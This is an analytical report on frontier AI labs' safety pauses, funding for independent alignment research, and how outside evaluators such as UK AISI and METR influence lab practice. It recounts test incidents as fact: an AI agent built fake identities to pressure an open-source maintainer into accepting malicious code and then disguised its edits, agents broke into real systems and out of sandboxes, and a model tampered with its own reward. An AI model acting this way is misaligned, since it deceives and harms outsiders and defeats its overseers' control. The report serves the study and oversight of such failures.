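Labs may slow down when they can see danger. OpenAI's behaviour in August fits this well, because Astra's results came from the company's own tests and OpenAI tightened its controls before releasing the model. It also risked falling behind by pausing while Anthropic carried on. Anthropic's behaviour fits less well, because in August it saw no need to slow down, even though Amodei acknowledged that it had also had incidents, if less severe ones. In November it delayed training without a new incident, although its staff had by then seen how capable the unreleased models were.

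If visible danger is the main reason labs pause, a closer race should make little difference. Labs would pause whenever a test produced an alarming result, and the pauses would get longer as models became more dangerous. That would be good news, but a model that hides its reasoning might pass the tests.

Another possibility is that labs are responding to bad publicity and politics. Condon reported that lawmakers and technology experts were pressing the labs to slow down when OpenAI announced its September pause. That month Sam Altman had told OpenAI's staff he was open to a voluntary pause with rival labs. According to Siddiqui, he said this after employees had resigned and former researchers' warnings had spread widely. Amodei's second essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Lotz notes that power was about to shift in Washington at the time and that calls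 for restrictions were growing.

But Anthropic had planned to begin its delay in November and announced it only on the last day of the month, so for some time it got no public credit. The White House also put little pressure on the labs. In September President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". If publicity and politics are what make the labs pause, then in a closer race they would still stop after an embarrassing incident, but would resume as soon as public attention faded. They would not pause for dangers that only their own staff knew about, and they would have a reason to keep those dangers secret.

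The pauses may also have happened because the labs gave up little by pausing. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments in August, and the company launched Astra within weeks. Customers wanted more compute than OpenAI could supply, so it could earn money from chips that weren't training models, at least where the hardware suited both training and serving customers. The two labs also slowed down together in November. Deutscher reports that Altman and Greg Brockman described a step similar to Anthropic's delay for OpenAI's next flagship model in the company's post *People must remain in control of the future*. They also wrote there that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

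If labs choose which pauses to keep by how much progress they lose, labs in a closer race would keep the pauses that delay them least and drop the ones that delay them most. If Anthropic were four weeks ahead of a rival, a training delay that set it back three days would use up about a tenth of its lead. Keeping the 14-day wait in place until AI research is fully automated would set it back about two weeks, or half its lead. A lab that cared mainly about its lead would go on announcing delays to training runs but would abandon the wait or apply it to fewer models. It would accept limits that slowed it down a lot only if its rivals had to accept them too, and Axios reported in September that labs were asking governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field.

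These explanations can be combined. Incidents and test results best explain when OpenAI paused, while the small sacrifice involved explains why the slowdowns left so much research running. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, has a similarly mixed view of Anthropic. He thinks it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. At other times, he says, circumstances force its decisions in ways that are not obvious.

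The 14-day wait is the best test of these explanations so far, because Anthropic loses more the longer it keeps the wait in place. If Anthropic makes the wait permanent while a rival less than a month behind refuses to adopt one, saying that Anthropic loses little by waiting will no longer be a good explanation. If Anthropic quietly drops the wait once a rival catches up, that will be strong evidence that race pressure determines how much a lab is willing to give up for safety.

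## Could independent researchers get models, compute and money in time?

Independent researchers can probably get enough compute and money for experiments on public models, but they are starting to lose access to the newest models. The field is also short of people who can lead projects or decide which ones to fund. Much of the new money may arrive only after AI has automated a good deal more of the research.

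### Who would do the work?

In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Marius Hobbhahn assumed that 100 to 500 people worked on alignment full time and guessed that there were 2 to 20 times as many suitable people as places for them. The low figure counts people who could contribute within a month of being hired, and the high one includes those who would need up to half a year and decent mentoring. He based the guess on impressions from hiring rounds and admitted he was biased, since he had just founded a safety organisation, Apollo Research.

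The field has grown since then. UK AISI alone has recruited more than 100 technical staff. But applicants still far outnumber places. In 2025 UK AISI's Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers, attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. UK AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60.

Not all of the other 740 were good. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, wrote in a forum reply that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending. But when his team looked for the opportunities it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. Both could be true if the field has plenty of capable researchers but few people who can design and run a project. Hobbhahn noticed that people with that experience usually get hired by the big labs and rarely start organisations.

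Labs can easily outbid everyone else. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, last updated in January 2025, put the full cost of a safety employee at OpenAI or Anthropic at about $600,000 a year. Hobbhahn suggested granting a new organisation $100,000 to $300,000 per person, including compute and office space. On those figures, one lab employee costs as much as two to six people outside the labs.

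The gap has probably widened, because lab staff also own shares. Anthropic went public in November 2026, and many of its employees will become millionaires when they sell, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). They have a strong reason to stay until they can sell, but after that they can afford to leave, which could eventually help independent research.

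AI agents could replace some of the missing junior researchers. They are less likely to replace the missing leaders, because choosing which safety projects to start was one of the tasks they did worst in the tests described earlier.

### How much money is there?

In March 2026, Hazell estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that 30 to 60 people worldwide were directing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in AI safety grants, and expected the total to pass $1 billion a year soon. Divided equally, $1 billion would be $17 million to $33 million for each grantmaker. At $1.67 million a grant, Open Philanthropy's historical average for AI safety, each would have to make 10 to 20 grants a year. That is manageable when the money goes to organisations they already know, but much harder when it goes to new groups asking for small sums. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*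 warns that much of the new money might take years to deploy.

Grantmakers can move faster in an emergency. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people lost grants that its foundation had promised them. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, having never made one before. She also said she couldn't look into any of them very deeply.

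Only part of the money goes to alignment research. When the Alignment Project started, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* calculated that Open Philanthropy had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, was the largest philanthropic funder in the field and Transformer's main funder. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that one of Coefficient Giving's larger commitments is a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after the attack on Hugging Face.

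These sums are tiny beside what a lab spends on computing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing bill at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, or about $109 million a day.

| Funding | Amount | Time Anthropic takes to spend as much on compute |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's technical alignment and oversight grants, 2024 | $12 million | Under 3 hours |
| The Alignment Project's first round | £27 million (about $36 million) | 8 hours |
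| Coefficient Giving's grant to Redwood Research | $36 million | 8 hours |
| Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK research agency ARIA | £59 million (about $79 million) | 17 hours |
| All AI safety grants, if they reach $1 billion a year | $1 billion | 9 days |

A fairer comparison is between the grants and Anthropic's spending on safety. Suppose Anthropic splits its compute evenly between research and serving customers, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If its compute spending totals $40 billion a year, a 6% safety share of research compute is worth about $1.2 billion. If outside funders had $1 billion a year and spent a quarter of it on compute, that $250 million could offset a fall in Anthropic's safety share from 6% to 4.75%. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, and after another year at that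 rate, the same $250 million would offset a fall of only about 0.3 percentage points.

Outside funders therefore can't protect against a large cut in a lab's safety compute by buying the same amount themselves. But they can pay for cheap work that labs neglect, such as theory and experiments on small models.

### When the new money would arrive

Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has now gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund.

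Most of this may go to other causes, since global health and animal welfare charities also hope for a share. But AI safety would need only a fortieth of Berger's $40 billion to get $1 billion a year.

Timing is a bigger problem. Pollard reports that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If they donate then, and the grants take as long as the Alignment Project's did, researchers will learn they have funding near the end of 2027. Frontier labs expect to remove people from the research process in 2027 or 2028. Some donors could give to existing organisations within days, which is one reason those organisations need to be ready to expand.

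### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a research fund, opened on 30 July 2025, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set deadlines of 10 September for first applications and 15 October for full ones, with decisions due by 19 November. The government announced the first 60 grants on 20 February 2026, nearly seven months after the fund opened. If AI progress doubled in speed, AI would advance as much in that time as it previously did in over 13 months.

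The schedule was quick for a government. UK AISI sorted the initial applications in a week, then gave each shortlisted team four weeks to improve its proposal with one of the institute's researchers. Payment was slower, since grantees are paid monthly in arrears once they have reported on their milestones, and can get an advance only in exceptional circumstances. A university can cover a month's costs, but a new group with a large computing bill might not be able to.

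The fund started with £15 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at £27 million by February, enough for an average of about £450,000 a project. The government also promised a second round that summer. The UK AI Security Institute later told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The 41 shortlisted teams that missed out in the first round therefore had no second round to enter. Relying on outside researchers as a backup requires longer-lasting funding.

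### Is money from labs independent?

OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the grant does not influence how the fund chooses projects. This is believable for the first round, because experts had already reviewed a large pool of proposals and OpenAI's money let UK AISI pay for more of them.

The fund still has several links to labs. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business contribute compute, and the advisory board includes a member of OpenAI's board and a scientist from Google DeepMind. Redwood's chief executive and several academics also sit on the advisory board, so no single company controls it. The greater risk is in the next funding round, because a fund that hopes for another contribution has a reason to avoid projects that would embarrass the contributor, even without being told to.

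OpenAI can afford to give more. It expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so its $7.5 million contribution equals about 80 minutes of that spending. Labs' earlier joint funding was on a similar scale. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of just over $10 million, which leading developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023.

OpenAI also thinks labs are best placed to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, while independent teams can explore theory and ideas that fit no company's plans. Those ideas would matter most if today's main methods stopped working on stronger models. This division of labour is sensible while labs do their part. But if a lab cuts its safety team, researchers who have spent years on theory won't be ready to take over its experiments.

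Philanthropic money is also tied to labs. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main funder, was an early investor in Anthropic, and his stake was expected to be worth billions, according to a *New York Times* article excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Owning the shares hasn't stopped him from saying publicly that he worries Anthropic and AI in general are advancing too quickly. Still, if outside researchers persuade the world to slow AI down, their funders will probably lose money.

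The opposite danger is a crash in the labs' value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Austin Chen (2026) asked how likely frontier labs were to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. One respondent passed on Claude's estimate of 10% but would have guessed higher. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding is worth less if AI is slowing down. That reasoning applies if the whole industry slows, but not if the government shuts down Anthropic in favour of a competitor, a case Chen raised. Safety donors would then lose a great deal of money while the danger stayed about the same.

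### Is there enough compute outside the labs?

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimated that the five labs with the most compute used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Epoch's later estimates for the five labs add up to the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips, or 38% of the 16 million it thinks were running worldwide. That total assumes new chips take three months to install. If they take six, only about 12 million were running and the labs' share was close to half.

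Independent researchers need very little of the remaining compute. At an illustrative price of $2 an hour per H100, the Alignment Project's whole £27 million would rent about 2,000 H100s for a year, or around one in every 8,000 of the world's supply. Many experiments are cheap. Anthropic's automated researchers reached their near-perfect score in April for about $18,000, so an average Alignment Project grant could pay for more than 30 projects of that size.

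Price is the more likely obstacle. By May, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. Both have been increasing their compute faster than the rest of the world. In Epoch's illustration, two labs that start with 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total have 40% after two and a half years. Chips would still be available near the end of a three-year crunch period, but independent researchers would have to bid against companies that can use the same chips to build better models.

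### What a grant buys a year later

The price of AI labour has fallen much faster than the price of chips has risen. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later.

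The price of a given level of performance falls fastest when that level is new, by 75-fold a year, and the decline slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Estimates also vary between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

A funder who waits a year gains only on the part of a grant that pays for AI labour. The table assumes salaries stay the same and chip rental prices rise another 30%.

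| What the grant pays for | What $1 million buys after a year, at today's prices |
|---|---|
| AI labour at a fixed level of ability, average rate | $13 million |
| AI labour at a level first reached two years ago | $4.7 million |
| Researchers' salaries | $1 million |
| Chip rental for experiments | $0.77 million |

The first row applies only to work that today's models can already do. Someone who needs next year's best model will have to pay what it costs then, and the cost of running frontier-level models has risen. A reader of Roodman and Bye added that finished work also requires retries, checking and human approval, and expected the price of all that to fall much more slowly.

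Waiting also has a cost. Let g be the factor by which the amount of work that a dollar buys rises over the year, and q the chance that the funder can still put the money to good use at the end of it. If the value of research is proportional to the amount of work, waiting is better when

q × g > 1.

With g at 13, a funder should wait if the chance is above 8%. If value grows only with the square root of the work, as Gan assumes for safety compute, g falls to √13, or 3.6, and the threshold rises to 28%. Under the same assumption, the slower 3.2-fold rate raises the threshold to 56%. For salaries, g is 1, so waiting has no price advantage.

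The calculation leaves out what other people would have done with the early results. A method found this year can shape a year of work elsewhere, and a project with four successive steps loses time that later labour can't fully restore if it starts late. After a year of falling AI prices, an outside group can afford 13 times as much AI labour of a given quality, but so can the capabilities teams at the labs it is trying to keep up with.

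### Which questions need unreleased models?

Researchers can study many alignment questions without a lab's newest model. They can download open-weight models, retrain them and examine their internals. In the August experiment on ten alignment failures, Anthropic's agents worked on small open models, and any outside group could do the same. Epoch AI describes open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as not too far behind in quality. Outsiders can study the behaviour of closed models that are on sale, but usually not their internals.

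| Question | What a researcher needs |
|---|---|
| Does a new training method make a model less likely to flatter its users? | An open-weight model |
| What happens inside a network when it gives a deceptive answer? | An open-weight model |
| How often does a commercial model cheat on coding tasks? | Paid access to that model |
| At what point in training did a fault appear? | Copies of the model saved during training |
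| Does the next model hide its reasoning from monitors? | The unreleased model |
| Would a lab's monitors catch its own agents misbehaving? | The unreleased model and the lab's internal systems |

The last two questions matter most to a safety case, and outsiders cannot answer them without a lab's help. Work on weaker models is only a partial substitute. When Anthropic tried one of its agents' best methods on a commercial model, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. An outside group without access to that model could have kept believing the method worked.

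Cotra suggested that a lab might stop selling its best models for commercial or strategic reasons, such as keeping its secrets or using its chips to train the next model if they were worth more for that. But in November 2026 Anthropic held back new frontier models because its safeguards were not ready. That can happen even in a close race.

Pausing a model's release until safety work catches up is well-intentioned, but it denies access to everyone outside the lab, including independent researchers who could help with that work. They can't look for faults in the model that most worries its makers or use it as an assistant, while Anthropic's staff can do both. If time horizons double every 3.6 months and outsiders get each model three months late, agents inside the lab can handle tasks about 1.8 times as long as those outside can. The difference grows with the length of the pause.

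A lab can avoid much of this by opening an unreleased model to a limited number of vetted researchers. UK AISI already has priority access to top models, and a few outside evaluators now work inside labs. Neither arrangement does much to help a university team that has a good idea but no relationship with the lab. Even limited access adds some risk that a dangerous capability will leak, and the risk grows with each additional user. The filters that stop criminals may also block legitimate tests of the same behaviour.

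### Spend now or hold a reserve?

Cotra thinks foundations should prepare to spend much more on AI labour and proportionately less on human researchers. A foundation could keep a reserve until agents become good at safety work, then spend billions on them. Besides lower prices, the main advantage is speed, since a funder can rent 10,000 agents in far less time than it would take to recruit 100 people. The funder can also choose the research after seeing which problems the agents are good at. If they turned out to be best at mathematics, for example, she would move grants towards more mathematical alignment research.

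Hobbhahn argued against saving a large "war chest" for the end. He thought a lot of research on current models would still be relevant later. He added that even if funders could identify the last year and wanted to spend more than half of their budget in it, they would need people who could spend it well, and those people learn by doing research beforehand. Cotra also rejects doing nothing until the crunch period.

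Falling prices reduce the need for a reserve. Suppose a fund spends the same amount on AI labour in each of three years, and each dollar buys 13 times as much as it did the year before. The fund buys 1 unit of work in the first year, 13 in the second and 169 in the third, so it gets 92% of its AI labour in the last year without saving any money. Saving all the money for the third year would buy 507 units instead of 183, or 2.8 times as much. But the fund would do no work for the first two years, and would start the third with nobody who had experience of directing agents.

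The agents' abilities are also still limited. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models, including the two that led its capabilities index, on its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch is the kind of independent research organisation that a reserve would pay to expand. Agents do much better on alignment problems that a computer can score, and funders have good reason to pay for more of that work now.

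The case for a reserve is therefore strongest for AI labour that isn't useful yet and weak for salaries and training. The money also has to be available soon. If the crunch period began in August 2026 and lasts just under three years, a foundation that plans to start spending in 2030 will miss it.

### Making a reserve usable

A cash reserve buys less compute if the price of compute rises. Cotra suggests investing part of the reserve in assets that rise with the price of compute, such as shares in Nvidia and other companies that sell chips. If the price of compute triples, a $100 million fund held entirely in cash can buy only a third as much as before. If half the fund is in assets that also triple, it grows to $200 million and can buy two thirds as much. If those assets instead lost 80% in a crash, the fund would fall to $60 million, though compute would probably be cheaper too.

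Many safety donors already have much of their wealth in AI, but Anthropic shares are a poor hedge against rising compute prices. Anthropic rents nearly all of the hardware it uses, so its costs rise when chips get more expensive.

A fund could also own chips, rent them to businesses until the crunch period starts, and then take them back for safety research. It would still need a model to run on them, and Cotra thinks getting one might require deals with labs, which would have to trust the fund with some of their most valuable secrets. Open-weight models are the obvious fallback, since labs can't withdraw copies that researchers have already downloaded.

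Foundations would also have to approve spending much faster. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually proposed a grant, and two to four layers of managers then reviewed it. Cotra doubted that this process would work for a billion-dollar decision about AI labour. Wiblin could imagine a foundation's leaders dithering for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm. A board could agree in advance what evidence it would need to release the first 10% of the money, such as AI agents completing a set of its grantees' past projects to a standard that the grantees accept.

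Cotra suggests that foundations regularly test how much of their grantees' work AI can do and track their AI spending separately, so that they notice if its share of spending isn't rising as models improve. Open Philanthropy was already paying for AI subscriptions and credits for many grantees when she said this. The software for directing large numbers of agents also takes time to build. One outside researcher thought it could take more than two years to set everything up, and considered this a bigger obstacle than access to the next frontier model. Agents can probably shorten that now, but a group that starts when the reserve opens will still be learning to use what it has bought during part of the crunch period.

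## Could outside findings change what labs do in time?

A case from the summer of 2026 suggests that outside findings can change, within about a month, how a lab tests and contains its models. There is much less evidence that they can make a lab do alignment work it has neglected. The whole process can take more than six months for a team that starts without access.

### From access to a changed decision

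An outside finding changes what a lab does only after five steps. Someone outside the lab has to get access to its models or records, find something, and get permission to publish it. The lab or a government then has to take notice, and the lab has to act.

Access can be slow to arrange even when a lab has promised it. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI signed its first agreements on 16 November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

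Outside investigators take anywhere from days to months to find something. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Ajeya Cotra of METR and another METR staff member worked at OpenAI's offices on six days to study the attack on Hugging Face. They focused on what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, and their account was public by the end of August.

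Whether an outside evaluator can publish its findings depends on its contract with the lab. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it. METR had better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four could veto the report, but each could redact information. Each could also leave the pilot without public notice, so a lab with embarrassing results could have dropped out without readers knowing it had taken part.

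A lab can also adopt a finding without changing much. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found the argument inadequately supported. By May, METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. A revision would improve the document, but it wouldn't mean that anyone at Anthropic had done different research.

The exchange was quicker for Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. METR (2026) saw an unredacted version dated 11 February and a revised version dated 3 March, and published its reviews of both on 12 March.

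| Step | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Access | OpenAI, from Altman's pledge to signed agreements | 9 weeks |
| Finding | UK AISI, from an agent's first unauthorised act to the alarm | 3 days |
| Finding | METR's study of faster research at Anthropic | 11 weeks |
| Finding and publication | METR's reviews of the Opus 4.6 report | 4 weeks |
| Publication | UK AISI's report on the same incident | 1 week |
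| Publication | *Frontier Risk Report*, after the assessment ended | 9 weeks |
| Attention | Anthropic, from OpenAI's disclosure of an attack to a search of its own records | 2 days |
| Adoption | Anthropic, from UK AISI's report to an announcement of changes | 4 weeks |

If a team already has access and every later step goes as quickly as it did for UK AISI, a lab could change its practice about five weeks after a model misbehaves. A team that starts without access and faces the longer delays in the table would need 9 + 11 + 9 + 4 = 33 weeks, or about seven and a half months. At twice the old pace, AI would advance as much in that time as it used to in 15 months.

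Even good access doesn't guarantee a timely warning. On 5 November, METR published its view that Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, might have crossed an early warning threshold.

### What UK AISI found in July 2026

UK AISI tests advanced models under voluntary agreements with the labs, as Country News notes, so it didn't have to negotiate access first. Anthropic has credited the institute and its American counterpart with improving the security of Anthropic's systems.

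UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an agent has to solve a hacking challenge. Seven models made a total of 122 attempts. The institute had switched off the developers' misuse filters and given the agents internet access because it wanted to see the most they could do. In 10 attempts, an agent acted against real people or organisations. The institute counted 19 such acts, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

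In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then created fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. An agent also left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

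Most of the 17 acts came from one sustained effort by a single agent, so they are closer to one serious incident than to 17 separate ones. The gap between 17 acts and two is therefore weak evidence of how often either model would do this, even though the two models made similar numbers of attempts, 43 for Mythos 5 and 35 for Sol.

UK AISI accepted some of the blame. Nobody was monitoring the test as it ran. The institute's general security system detected data leaving through Tor, an anonymity network, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. Some of the prompts contained mistakes that led the agent to think it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, and nobody had told it not to deceive people. Those mistakes don't fully explain its misbehavior, because it also misbehaved in some runs where it had all the instructions it needed.

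### How much of Anthropic's response came from the report?

Anthropic started to act before UK AISI noticed anything. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cyber tests and stopped all such tests the same day. On 30 July, it disclosed that three of its models had got into real computer systems during tests, the first of them in April.

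In a critical letter, US Representative Greg Casar pointed out that the first incident had gone unnoticed for about three months and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught it.

UK AISI published its report on 4 August. Anthropic replied that day that it was working with the institute to learn what Mythos 5 had understood about its situation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes what the company had changed by then. It mentions sandboxes (the closed environments where agents run) and reinforcement learning environments (the tasks models train on).

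| What Anthropic did | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Searched its transcripts and stopped its cyber tests | OpenAI's disclosure |
| Added a filter that blocks escape attempts during internal tests | Its own incidents |
| Made its sandboxes harder to break out of | OpenAI's disclosure and its own incidents |
| Paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks | Its own incidents and UK AISI's |
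| Set rules for outside organisations that run cyber tests | Its own incidents and UK AISI's |
| Rebuilt its checks on training environments and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | Problems it had noticed by April |

News coverage gave similar reasons for the halt in testing and the pause in training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) linked the halt in outside cyber tests to the incidents Anthropic had disclosed in July. In Fortune, Nolan (2026) linked the training pause to both Anthropic's incidents and UK AISI's. The training pause became public only on 31 August, although Anthropic had said earlier that month that it did not need to slow down.

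UK AISI's influence is easiest to see in the new rules for testers. Tests should run without internet access by default, and testers should confirm that a task is solvable, tell the model what is off limits and monitor it live. UK AISI had admitted a fault corresponding to each of these rules. But the overlap doesn't prove influence, because Anthropic's own incidents point to some of the same rules. In those incidents, someone had left internet access open by mistake while the prompt told Claude it had none.

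UK AISI can therefore take some credit for the rules and perhaps for the training pause, but not for the halt to testing or the search for earlier incidents, which both came first. Anthropic would probably have made most of the containment changes anyway.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with nearly the same access as an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main reason to use them. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before release, but the attack on Hugging Face happened much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught it. A lab's monitoring and response to warnings also matter, and a tester can't examine those by querying a model.

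Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such team in October. Six METR staff have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic has no veto over what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

OpenAI followed in November with assessments by four organisations, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six people will look for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or that of their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation. The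 other two organisations are METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models and safety practices, with access like an employee's | Particular questions that OpenAI agrees with each assessor |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes independently |
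| Redactions and delays | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| How it can end | Anthropic can withdraw the access | Apollo's pilot runs for four months and Transluce's for six weeks |

OpenAI's version is narrower than the one Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called it much more restrictive. Mowshowitz thinks it breaks the pledge, though he is glad it exists and likes the choice of assessors.

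Apollo did secure the useful right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. METR's autumn study of Anthropic shows why that matters. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and Brinsa notes that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got the chance. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check on how much compute went to safety was dropped from the study midway. Readers who know about these limits can give the study's conclusions less weight. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that redactions made METR's work harder to check.

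Gyges (2026), the harshest critic of the arrangement, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the people it assesses. METR itself discloses connections that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit: some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it shares a building with some lab staff.

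The point about authority is hard to answer. The one about closeness is weaker, since METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold. But outside scrutiny now depends heavily on METR. It has staff inside Anthropic, is one of OpenAI's four assessors, and investigated the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic and UK AISI also planned to have it review their incidents from the summer. A blind spot at METR could therefore affect most of what the public learns about Anthropic and OpenAI.

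### Why an audit can't do the missing work

The summer's incidents probably had causes that only Anthropic could remove. By spring 2026 it was producing reinforcement learning environments faster than its systems could vet them. In April it froze changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt the checks, and found problems in more than 10% of the environments in use. Some rewarded cheating, and others contained tasks that didn't work. Faulty environments still got through afterwards, sometimes because a human reviewer had dismissed a correct warning.

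Anthropic suspected that faults like these had contributed to the incidents, so it trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Several of Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe in the same simulated cyber tests.

UK AISI could report that Mythos 5 behaved badly, but it could not repair the training tasks that may have caused the behavior. An embedded evaluator might have told Anthropic that one environment in ten was faulty, but Anthropic's engineers would still have had to spend the month fixing the faulty ones.

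The same is true of research that nobody has done. Suppose a convincing safety case needs 500 researcher-months of alignment work, and the lab has done 200. Six evaluators spend four months (24 researcher-months) on an audit that identifies every gap. The lab is still 300 researcher-months short. If the six had done alignment research instead, they would have closed 8% of that shortfall. The audit is the better use of their time only if the lab responds by moving people to safety or slowing down, and in most cases nobody can make it do either.

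### What outside authority adds

Authority makes the most difference at the last step, where the lab decides whether to act. If an evaluator has a 60% chance of finding a serious problem and a 90% chance of publishing it in time, and the lab has a 30% chance of acting on it, the chance of a changed decision is 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.3, or about 16%. Better access that raised the chance of finding the problem to 90% would bring the overall chance to about 24%, while a rule that raised the lab's chance of acting to 90% would bring it to about 49%.

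The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a small step in that direction. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to audit against. If a first audit starts on 31 December and takes 11 weeks, as METR's study at Anthropic did, it will finish in mid-March.

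A common deadline has an advantage over a voluntary pilot, because no company falls behind the other five by complying. But the accord is also voluntary, and each company hires its own auditor. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI already presents its narrow pilots as a way of meeting its commitments under the accord. The other companies could do the same unless the January standards require more.

Pistillo and colleagues propose something more specific. They want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to set a standard for reporting how far each lab has handed its research over to AI. Labs would report to the government, in public, or both, and independent assessors would examine the figures. The suggested measures include:

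- the share of deliberately planted flaws that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss
- the time from an agent's action to a flag, from the flag to a human review, and from the review to a fix
- how automated each kind of research task is, with a warning for any line of research in which AI leads every task
- how much compute agents can spend on experiments without asking anyone
- which decisions the lab reserves for people, and every case in which an agent made one anyway

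By the second measure, OpenAI took 2 hours and 48 minutes to handle the incident described earlier. A lab could shorten its times by letting AI agents handle flags themselves, so Pistillo and colleagues would count those cases separately. If the times suddenly grew longer, the government would know that human reviewers were overwhelmed, and it could step in. Two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, would give cabinet secretaries emergency powers for such a case.

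These reports would be much easier to compare than the figures labs now choose to publish. However, they would measure oversight of AI agents but not how much alignment research a lab does. A lab could catch every planted flaw within minutes and still not know how to align its next model.

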